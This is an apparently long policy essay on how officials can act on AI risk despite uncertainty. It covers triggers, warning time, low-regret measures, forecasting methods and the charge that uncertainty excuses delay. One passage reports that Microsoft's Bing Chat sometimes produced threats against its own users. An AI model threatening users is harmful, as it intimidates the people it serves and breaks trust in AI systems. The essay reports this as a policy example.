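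Officials can also delay a costly measure until they see a trigger. People who disagree about the odds can often support the same trigger. Suppose the government will pay the 8 only if a reliable signal shows that fast progress is coming. The adviser at 10 percent expects the government to spend 0.8 and avoid a loss of 2. The adviser at 60 percent expects it to spend 4.8 and avoid a loss of 12, which is better than buying today. A skeptic who is sure that the signal will never come gives up very little by agreeing to act on it.

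All this depends on the signal arriving early enough:

time from signal to harm > time to notice it + time to decide + time to build the response

A US agency waits about a year and a half for new money. If the signal comes six months before the harm, the trigger will work but the agency won't have a response ready. The advisers disagree again once warnings can come too late. In the example, the adviser at 60 percent should prefer to wait only if the warning would come in time in at least 56 percent of the futures with fast progress. Otherwise he should want to buy now. The adviser at 10 percent should prefer to wait in any case, because buying now is a bad bargain for him.

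CSET says an explosion would be hard to recognise in advance and might happen in secret, so the warning could well come late in the case that worries people most. CSET wants preparation to start now, and it couldn't consistently advise officials to wait for clear signs of an explosion before they start on anything slow to build. But an official who reads only that experts disagree and that better indicators are on the way could easily conclude that they should wait.

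Lowering the trigger helps less than it seems to. Officials could decide to act as soon as AI runs most of the experiments at a leading company, but that could happen in the fizzle and the bottleneck as well as in the explosion. They would then pay the 8 in nearly every future, just as if they had bought the measure at the start.

Some dangers come with enough warning to prepare. IFP estimated in August 2026 that Chinese and openly available models trail the best American ones by about eight months. So when an American company releases a model with a dangerous new hacking ability, defenders know roughly when others will have it too. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to strengthen defences. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but new US power transmission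 projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build.

Officials can therefore sort measures by how long they take. They can leave quick ones until a trigger is met, but they have to start slow ones before the evidence arrives, or accept that these won't be ready if progress is fast. They can also take small steps now to make a later response quicker, such as drafting a law, hiring the staff who would enforce it, or testing equipment. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue for building this kind of government capacity early. They write that if it begins only when the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed."

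### What rival plans have in common

An official can compare existing proposals instead of simulating thousands of futures. Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this for CSET in *AI Governance at the Frontier*. They compared five American proposals: OpenAI's policy on frontier risks, a plan from three civil society groups, an academic paper on regulating frontier AI, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and a framework from a group of US senators. For each one, they asked why to govern AI, what to govern, who should do it and how, then listed the conditions that had to hold for the proposal to work.

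All five proposals relied on frameworks for managing risk, on companies disclosing information about their AI development, and on ways for developers, users and government to share information. Four of the five assumed that the government had enough technical talent for jobs such as setting standards. Four also assumed that there were outside auditors who could inspect AI systems. The proposals agreed much less about techniques. For example, only two or three relied on watermarking AI output, preventing the theft of models or tracking who uses large amounts of computing power.

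Mina Narayanan and colleagues advise officials to start with the conditions that the five proposals have in common. Funding ways to share information, for example, would help all five, so officials can do it before choosing among them. This advice is useful, especially because many of these conditions aren't yet met. The US government is short of technical staff, and standards for AI audits are poor.

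But agreement among advocates is weaker evidence than the RAND method aims for. A plan is robust if it works in many futures, whereas these five proposals could share an assumption and all fail together when it turns out to be false. The authors themselves warn that an untrue shared assumption could undermine "entire governance frameworks". They also counted an assumption as shared if only two proposals held it. (With just five proposals, they could hardly have asked for many more.)

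The paper acknowledges that timing matters but leaves out the question of when to govern, because the proposals it reviewed rarely discussed the order in which to do things. The proposals also didn't make clear whether their writers thought that, say, capable auditors already existed or expected them to exist later. This is a serious omission for an official worried about warning time. If it takes three years to train enough auditors, a plan that depends on them is fine if AI progresses slowly but won't help if it progresses quickly, however many proposals include it.

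In their 2026 essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman take a similar approach to strategy. They argue that confident policies rest on hidden assumptions. People who want America to prioritize the most advanced research tend to assume that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy, while those who want it to focus on spreading American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman set out eight possible worlds for strategists to plan across, and say that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age." Officials can keep eight worlds in mind, but not a million. However, a small set may miss many of the problems that turn up, as Lempert and colleagues pointed out about scenario exercises in general.

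### Preparing the option to slow down

The July 2026 letter from AI company employees is a good example of a modest request that prepares for a policy with potentially serious drawbacks. Its signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stressed that it asked for mechanisms to use later, not for a change of pace now.

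Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of fast progress might pay for the tools and still oppose using them. The agreement is only about paying for them. Congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the letter in August as part of his case for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The letter had not requested such rules. Someone who thinks any slowdown would be a mistake might also worry that a government with the tools would be tempted to use them, and would count this as a drawback of having them.

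IFP's August 2026 report was a response to the letter. It found that the risks were poorly understood but serious enough to justify some preparation. It also gave a political reason to prepare: if something went badly wrong, frightened politicians might reach for blunt measures such as a ban on new data centres. It set five criteria for any measure taken now:

- It should target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
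- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never arrive.
- It should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries.
- It should not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion is the cost argument in words. IFP then proposed 23 measures that it believed met all five.

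| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Require companies to report incidents and how they manage risk |
| Government capacity | 3 | Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | 1 | Have CAISI write guidelines for very rapid progress |
| Verification | 6 | Develop ways to check what a data centre is doing |
| Resilience | 2 | Spend $80 million a year on early warning of new diseases |
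| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Work on shared guidelines with China |

Many of these cost little by the standards of the federal budget, but they still need to be worth the money. Suppose that spending $84 million on CAISI would reduce the damage from a $100 billion disaster by 1 percent (these figures are invented, apart from the budget). That would save $1 billion if the disaster happened, so the spending would break even if the chance of the disaster that year were 8.4 percent. For a $1 trillion disaster, the break-even probability would be 0.84 percent. CAISI would also do useful work on ordinary AI risks, which lowers the break-even probability further.

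The verification proposals are arguably the most urgent, because the research might take years and so shouldn't be left until after an alarm. Companies or countries that agreed to limit some kinds of research would want to know that the others were complying. Inspectors might meter a data centre's power consumption, since training a model and running a finished one use electricity in different patterns. Or they might repeat a small sample of its computations to see whether the results match what its owner reported. None of this technology is ready, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world are working on it. IFP warns that without it, a reliable international agreement would probably require mass inspections or shutting down data centres.

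The largest group of measures is harder to defend as neutral between fast and slow AI progress. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead over China from about eight months to perhaps more than two years, so that American companies could slow down without being overtaken. If that worked, it would help directly with the warning problem. But export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and China might respond by racing harder. IFP would also make it easier to build power plants and data centres, which someone who fears runaway AI might consider harmful regardless of cost. This is the kind of disagreement about goals that Lempert and colleagues include in their definition, and calling a measure low-regret doesn't resolve it.

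Under IFP's version of pacing, the government would specify which automated research activities were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, officials would encourage it to move people and computing power into safety research, defences or practical uses of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than today's. A threshold might be an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, or helping someone make an effective biological weapon with cheap, commercially available equipment. IFP offers these only as illustrations and leaves the actual thresholds to CAISI.

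This is more specific than CSET's list of options because it names an agency, a budget and a task. But it doesn't yet commit officials to a response in advance. Crossing a threshold "would trigger consideration of efforts to reallocate resources", and that consideration could take a long time. IFP also recommends that companies share their data on research automation voluntarily, with legal duties to publish reserved for matters such as risk management and incidents. That may be the right balance between openness and commercial secrecy, but officials could miss a threshold based on the pace of research if a company chose not to publish its numbers.

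### Planning for the hardest case

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of RAND also accept that nobody knows exactly how AI will develop, but they recommend a different rule, which is to assume the worst. They recall how the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset an American president's plans. In all three cases, they write, officials could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult form those forces might take. They want leaders to be ready for AI events that could come this decade, or even during the present presidential term.

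Their examples are all crises that happened. A fair test of the rule would also count the worst cases that governments spent heavily to prepare for and that never happened. In the invented example, an official who assumed the worst would pay anything up to 20 to prevent the loss of 20. She would pay 19 even if she privately put the chance of fast progress at only 10 percent, which would make the expected saving 2. If she did this for every disaster someone could describe, she would soon run out of money.

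It also isn't obvious which case is the worst. An official who dreads China reaching advanced AI first, and dominating the world for good, will want to race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, think that an all-out race driven by exactly this fear is itself a serious danger to the United States. Drawing on the ways in which the two superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, they would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to get through the transition without a disaster, whatever course it takes, while keeping as many options open as possible. They would neither try to win the race nor restrict the pace of progress. Two officials who both assumed the worst could thus follow opposite policies, depending on which disaster they had in mind. (Rideout isn't necessarily cheap either,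 since new military defences can cost a great deal.)

Chorev and Predd's advice is easier to accept if it means writing plans for the hardest case instead of buying everything those plans might require. Predd also worked on a RAND exercise in which participants had to respond to a fictional AI-driven crisis, a "robot insurgency". In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report that participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis began. An exercise can show officials what they would wish they had done, but it isn't evidence that the crisis is likely. A written plan costs little more than the salaries of the people who write it, so the adviser at 10 percent could readily support one. Rebuilding the country's infrastructure costs far more, and an official would have to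 decide how likely she thought the crisis was before paying for it.

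## The case for giving officials probabilities

An official who has to judge how likely a crisis is before she pays for protection against it will want someone to estimate the probability. Two advisers who put the chance of fast AI progress at 10 percent and 60 percent can both truthfully tell her that nobody knows how fast it will be. If that is all they tell her, she can't know how much they disagree. Advocates of probabilistic forecasts object that calling progress "deeply uncertain" leaves this information out.

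A probability doesn't pretend to certainty. Someone who gives an event a 20 percent chance has said that it probably won't happen. The official can compare the 20 percent with the break-even probability of a measure she is considering, and once the date has passed, anyone can check how the forecaster did. The usual yardstick is the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80 percent scores 0.04 and one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.64. A single score proves little, because events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. Officials can use averages over hundreds of questions to see whose probabilities deserve attention, but they can't score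 an adviser who only says that things are uncertain.

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues recall General Gray, who worked on the plans for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Sixteen years later, he still regretted not insisting on figures, because he thought people had misunderstood what the Joint Chiefs of Staff meant by "fair". Friedman and colleagues also found that rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament into the kinds of categories intelligence analysts use made the forecasts less accurate.

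### Foretell

CSET once gave officials numbers itself. From 2020 to January 2022 it ran Foretell, a website where about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted figures that mattered for technology and security policy. The rationale for the site, set out in *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020), is also an argument against planning for every future at once. The paper says that the best policies hold up in all scenarios, "but robustness comes at a cost". It argues that as one scenario becomes more probable than the others, officials should aim more at that one and hedge less.

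The questions officials care about, such as how tense relations with China will be in five years, are too vague to score and too distant to forecast well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had proposed replacing each big question with a cluster of small ones. CSET's version went like this:

1. **Describe some scenarios.** CSET combined rising or falling US–China tension with a booming or declining AI industry. It dropped one of the four combinations as unlikely, which left three pictures of 2025.
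2. **Find predictors.** These are trends that would come before a scenario, such as growing tension.
3. **Choose metrics.** For tension, CSET used trade with China, visas for highly accomplished Chinese nationals, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
4. **Make two forecasts of each metric.** The crowd gave one, and a statistical program produced the other by extending the past figures.
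5. **Compare them.** The gap between the two is the "trend departure".

A gap that would be startling in a steady series may be nothing unusual in an erratic one, so CSET divided it by the range within which the program expected the result to fall:

trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95 percent interval

CSET later published a worked example using US–China trade in 2020. A projection from past figures put trade at $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, or $125 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the interval's width gives a trend departure of −0.8. Trade came to $560 billion, an actual departure of −0.5, so the crowd was off by 0.3 and the projection by 0.5. The forecasters correctly expected trade to fall short of the trend, but they overestimated the shortfall.

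In October 2020 the crowd's departures on the four measures of tension were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of about 0.6. Giving trade half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth would raise the average to 0.8. Page and colleagues could then have added up the predictors to score each scenario, but with so few metrics they thought this would multiply the errors. So officials learned which way the crowd leaned, but got no probabilities for the 2025 scenarios.

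On the first 16 of these questions to resolve, the crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projection's was about 0.55. The crowd did better on eight questions, the projection did better on three, and they roughly tied on five. CSET advised caution because there were few questions and they covered periods of different lengths. Some forecasters might also have seen data from the period they were predicting, although CSET checked the riskiest cases and found this made no real difference.

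The projection was also easy to beat because it didn't account for the pandemic. One of the two largest departures from it was in the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, which people living through 2020 might have guessed. The crowd did less well on questions closer to AI policy. It expected the Defense Department's AI contracts and grants to rise well above their trend, but both came in below it. It also failed to predict a sharp decline in funding for facial recognition companies and in media controversy about them.

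In a separate trial, CSET tested whether forecasts could help people who disagreed about a big question, the future of relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. It interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then split them into those who expected relations to improve over five years and those who didn't. Both groups forecast a set of relevant metrics, as did a crowd of nearly 400 people, who made more than 2,700 forecasts. The two groups differed significantly on three metrics: how many Americans would have low confidence in the military, how much revenue the big technology companies would earn, and how much their defence contracts would be worth. The crowd sided with the pessimists on all three, so the optimists could see which of their expectations outsiders doubted.

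But nearly half of the optimists also thought that a stronger American technology sector would improve the relationship, while none of the pessimists did. No forecast of the sector's revenue could settle this disagreement, because it was about what the revenue would lead to. The dispute over automated AI research is partly like this, since people who accept the same measurements disagree about what follows from them.

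CSET called the trial a proof of concept. In January 2022, according to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER, a larger programme that produces forecasts to support US government decisions. A University of Maryland laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs run INFER. The trial's published results were mostly encouraging, so they don't explain why CSET later gave advice without numbers. A better explanation may be that Foretell forecast metrics over the next year or two, while officials asking about advanced AI want to know about much later dates.

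### The numbers on offer in 2026

CSET's workshop report gave no figure for the likelihood of an explosion in AI research, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts writes for governments, includes forecasts of a similar development. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent. Superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records on other questions, gave 8 percent. They raised this to 18 percent for a scenario in which AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

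An official can use the gap between 8 and 20 percent to see which measures the two groups would disagree about. If fast progress would cause a loss of 20, as in the earlier invented example, both groups should support a fully effective measure that costs 1 and reject one that costs 8. They disagree only about measures that cost between 1.6 (8 percent of 20) and 4 (20 percent of 20), so she can set aside the argument about probabilities until somebody proposes one. She also learns from the 18 percent figure which observation would change the superforecasters' minds, and by how much.

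The Forecasting Research Institute supplies such numbers through a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of frontier AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consults only one expert will therefore miss much of the uncertainty, even if that expert is candid about their own doubts.

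In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The survey set a high bar: AGI had to outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. The dates that the institute reports assume that it does. Multiplying by 80 percent gives a rough idea of the overall odds:

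| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Overall, the experts put the date of an even chance somewhere between 2050 and 2065, but a busy reader who sees "median 2050" will think they expect an even chance by 2050. The superforecasters gave similar answers, with a median of 2047.

Readers also need to know exactly which question the forecasters answered. LEAP asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23 percent. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and later corrected the wording.

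Some of the figures that officials receive aren't probabilities. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, emailed its members and partner institutions a survey about the world in 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses. People moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how widely they expected the ability to build frontier AI to have spread. Some 46 percent expected two or three actors to keep it and 54 percent expected dozens to have it, but only 10 percent chose a position near the middle, so an average would describe few people's views. A slider position shows how much spread someone expects, not how likely it is, so an official can't compare it with a break-even probability. The split also depends on who answered, since 61 percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected concentration,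 but only 32 percent of those aged 65 or over, the largest age group, did.

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, reviews other people's forecasts and finds no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would clearly stop progress. It tells European officials that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a "non-trivial chance" of an earlier arrival. It gives no probability for that range, so if AGI arrives in 2045, nobody will be able to say whether the report was wrong. A hurried reader might also take the range to mean that AGI will probably arrive within it, which the report says it does not claim. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about one in five, though for a more demanding kind of AGI.

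Negele and colleagues quote a speech that shows how officials may rely on point forecasts when they lack probabilities. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. The new point forecast was about 25 years earlier than the old one.

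### Late dates that are still early

In a 2025 essay, *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, Toner used forecasts in a way that doesn't require officials to choose between them. She recalled that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought extremely advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, security and international agreements, which could take decades. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought such work was a waste of time. By 2025, many of these sceptics were themselves saying 10 or 20 years. If that timeline justified preparation before ChatGPT, it should still do so.

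This suits uncertainty-first advice well, because an official can accept it whichever side is right. But it works only because the sceptics had attached dates to their scepticism, and only if those dates contain some information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives a reason for doubt. The 2026 review reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a 2018 paper, to 2047 in a 2023 survey. This may be a response to real progress, or it may continue an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. (In 2023, 2047 was 24 years away.)

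A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that long timelines had become short mainly among people in technology circles. Someone had recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI would soon be able to do their jobs, and they laughed. LEAP's figures support this objection, since they leave roughly a 40 percent chance that AGI will come after 2065 or not at all this century, which is a long timeline even by the old standard. Toner's argument still holds for an official who thinks a roughly 60 percent chance of AGI by 2065 is worth preparing for.

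The philosopher Toby Ord makes the case for using all the dates at once in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He agrees that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and he puts his ignorance into numbers. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 years to 100. Even Kokotajlo, a leading believer in early dates, spreads his probabilities widely. Ord works out what they imply for American presidents:

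| When transformative AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
|---|---|
| Current presidential term | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Ord imagines a policymaker looking at such a forecast and saying that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a pretty good summary, though it understates how much information the forecast contains. For example, the next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for that term would be ignoring the 65 percent chance that it doesn't happen then.

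Ord warns officials against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. Suppose a mayor hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year. It's credible that it won't erupt, but she'd be irresponsible to act as if that were certain. He thinks waiting for the uncertainty to clear is no better, because it probably won't clear until the events are under way.

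Ord wants society to spread its efforts across the possible arrival dates of transformative AI, giving early dates somewhat more than their probability alone would justify because people will be least prepared then. But he also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years has about a four-in-five chance of being ready in time. An official could use the same reasoning to judge a school for AI auditors. If she knows only that AI might arrive before the first class graduates, she can't tell whether the risk is minor or large enough to abandon the school.

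### How officials react to numbers

Giving officials a number doesn't guarantee that they will use it well. Before American forces raided a compound in Pakistan in 2011, President Obama's advisers had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was there. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance at 60 percent and some analysts at 40 percent. Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", and in other accounts he treated it as a coin flip.

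Many intelligence professionals distrust numerical probabilities because they fear that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and so encourages leaders to act on weak evidence. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, mostly American officers around the rank of colonel, and on about 3,000 members of the public.

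In the first experiment, people read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme to aid foreign security forces. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the risks in words and the other half saw them in percentages, so that "likely" became "65 percent". Everyone then rated their support for going ahead on a seven-point scale.

| Who took part | What they read | Change in support when the risks were in numbers |
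|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three proposals | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 other officials | One version of the hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three proposals | −0.45 |

Numbers didn't make people readier to act. When given numbers, the second group of officials also became keener to wait for more information, with an average rating of 4.11 instead of 3.14. But the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes mainly from one version of one story, in which analysts gave a 65 percent chance that the hostages were in the building and an 80 percent chance of rescuing them alive if they were. Officials could multiply these to get 52 percent, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". This might explain the result, though Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser left the cause open.

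This is only partly reassuring for AI policy. Hesitation may save lives when a general is considering a raid, but a minister who asks for another study of AI may lose the time he needed to prepare.

The second experiment was less favourable to numbers. The first group of officials and another 1,561 members of the public estimated probabilities themselves on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who chose from seven phrases. Other scoring methods gave gaps of 6 to 17 percent. People using percentages gave extreme estimates more often, and this overconfidence accounted for the difference. Without the weakest quarter of the officials, the gap shrank to 5 percent, and among the better half it wasn't statistically significant.

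It therefore seems wise to give officials probabilities from practised forecasters, and to train those who must make their own. Training needn't take long. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, which drew on 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

Officials also have to revise a probability when evidence arrives. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied this with 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest aid staff and researchers. Each person assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment, saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville chose at random whether the results were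 better or worse than the person had expected, and whether the margin of error was wide, narrow or missing.

The policymakers initially expected larger gains than the researchers did and were more confident in their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes. All three groups tended to revise their estimates more after good news than after bad. They also seemed to give too little weight to the margin of error, but that result was weaker and in several tests not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville simulated the combined effect of the two biases on someone who reads six studies. This person would expect a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while a perfectly rational reader would expect 4.1. The biased reader's 95 percent range for the true value would also be 31 percent too narrow.

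Yet the same people did respond to margins of error when they recommended how to spend real money. After seeing wide margins, they recommended 8.4 percentage points less for the programme and 5.7 points more for further research. They also revised their beliefs more accurately when shown a study's sample size than when shown the equivalent margin of error. Forecasters who advise officials on AI could try something similar, such as giving the median date for a milestone along with how many of 100 experts expect it by 2030. Nobody knows yet whether this would work as well for AI as it did for school enrolment.

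### Do the numbers mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of unprecedented AI events are meaningless. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain has seen thousands of similar days, but there are no past cases of AGI to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate its probability. On this view, the figure is only an intuition expressed as a percentage, and using it in a cost-benefit calculation makes the result look more reliable than it is.

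Narayanan nevertheless co-wrote LEAP's founding paper with Murphy and colleagues. This is consistent with the objection because many of the panel's questions are about outcomes measurable within a few years, such as AI's share of American electricity use in 2030, which the median expert put at 7 percent. The objection is much stronger against a probability of AGI before 2100, since hardly anyone in office now will live to see how that forecast turns out.

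Defenders of probabilities can reply that every decision about a measure implies a probability. That shows why an official needs a number, but it doesn't show that anybody has a good one. A forecaster's record on short-term questions would be reassuring if the same skill applied to distant and unfamiliar events. Foretell's clusters of small questions were meant to connect short-term forecasts to such events, but even Page and colleagues pointed out that forecasts are most accurate over short periods.

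AI forecasts have also changed sharply in a short time. Forethought reports that the average predicted time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Some of this drop was a sensible response to ChatGPT and its successors. But an official who had trusted the site at the start would have put off any preparation that took less than a few decades.

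The objection matters least for the cheapest measures, which may be worth taking even if the estimates of 8 and 20 percent are both several times too high.

### A trend forecast that was half right

Extending a measured trend can mislead, as CSET's own experience shows, though it may look safer than asking people for their opinions. In January 2022, CSET's *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022) examined how long AI could go on improving by using more computing power. Lohn and Musser started from a well-known estimate that the computing power behind record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than elevenfold each year. If that continued, they calculated, then by the end of 2025 training a single model would take every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. They concluded that growth at this rate couldn't last long, and that further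 progress would require shifting partly from "more compute" to more efficient methods and more specialised applications.

They were right that the old rate couldn't last. According to Negele and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling roughly every five months. Over four years, that is about 600-fold growth, compared with nearly 18,000-fold at the earlier rate.

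But 600-fold growth is hardly a turn away from computing power. The choice of starting point may also have exaggerated the slowdown. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* gives a doubling time of six months for the whole period since deep learning took off, and by that measure growth since 2020 has been slightly faster than before. Developers did find more efficient methods, as Lohn and Musser expected, but they combined them with much more computing power, and the leading companies kept building general-purpose models. They also began using the extra chips for models that work through a problem at length before answering.

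An official who read in 2022 that the growth in training compute "cannot be sustained for long" could reasonably have expected AI progress to lose its main driver within a few years. Lohn and Musser had shown that the particular rate of growth they studied had to slow, but not by how much, and the policy question depended on the amount. If they had given, say, a 30 percent chance of at least fourfold growth each year until 2025, the official would have known how seriously to take that possibility, which came true. CSET could also have scored the forecast for accuracy later.

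## The charge that uncertainty becomes a reason to wait

An official who hears that nobody can predict when advanced AI will arrive may decide to do nothing until somebody can. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), gives the fullest warning about this. It argues against the demand for "evidence-based" AI policy and is not about CSET. That demand had become popular in 2024 during the fight over a California bill that the governor then vetoed. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that many of the people making the demand doubted that AI would ever cause a catastrophe. The demand implied that lawmakers should leave such risks alone until somebody had shown that they were real.

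Casper and colleagues object when officials cite a lack of evidence as a reason to postpone a rule that would produce that evidence.

### How waiting for evidence can prevent it

An official who acts only on strong evidence will mostly deal with harms that are easy to measure. Developers can test whether a language model makes openly racist remarks and train it to stop. Models that pass such tests still describe people from different groups in subtly different ways, which is much harder to detect. Some tests also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a review that found many tests for harmlessness mostly reflected how capable a model was.

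Harms that have never happened before are even easier to neglect. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings before the tenth. Nine good flights were weak evidence of safety, because even if every launch had a 10 percent chance of disaster (an invented figure), all nine would go well 39 percent of the time. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence, because next year's systems will differ from this year's.

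Companies hold much of the existing evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes produced threats against its own users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. A company may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers often advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opposing lawyer could show the document to a jury. Companies have lost cases partly because of such documents. Casper and colleagues cite Grimshaw v. Ford, a 1981 ruling about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank.

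Together, these facts can trap a cautious official:

1. She will regulate only when she has strong evidence of harm.
2. Companies hold much of that evidence and have little reason to publish it, or even to record it.
3. A law could make them do both, but she rejects the law because the evidence of harm is weak.
4. The evidence stays weak.

Casper and colleagues avoid this problem by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, while process regulation governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require a label, because the label supplies some of the missing information.

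This distinction fits the earlier cost calculation, in which a low-cost measure was worth adopting even if the danger was fairly unlikely. But Casper and colleagues sound too certain that the costs are low. They call the risk of burdening the wrong company with paperwork "practically negligible", which is fair for a single registration form. A long list of duties with outside assessors costs more, and some of CSET's workshop participants feared that legal duties would make companies more guarded.

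### Tobacco, oil and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues print three quotations and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. In the first, a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In the second, Fred Singer, arguing against climate policy in 1990, wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is the one about AI, and it comes from a letter by members of Congress who opposed the California bill. The paper ends with S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign of delay. He wrote after leaving the company that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

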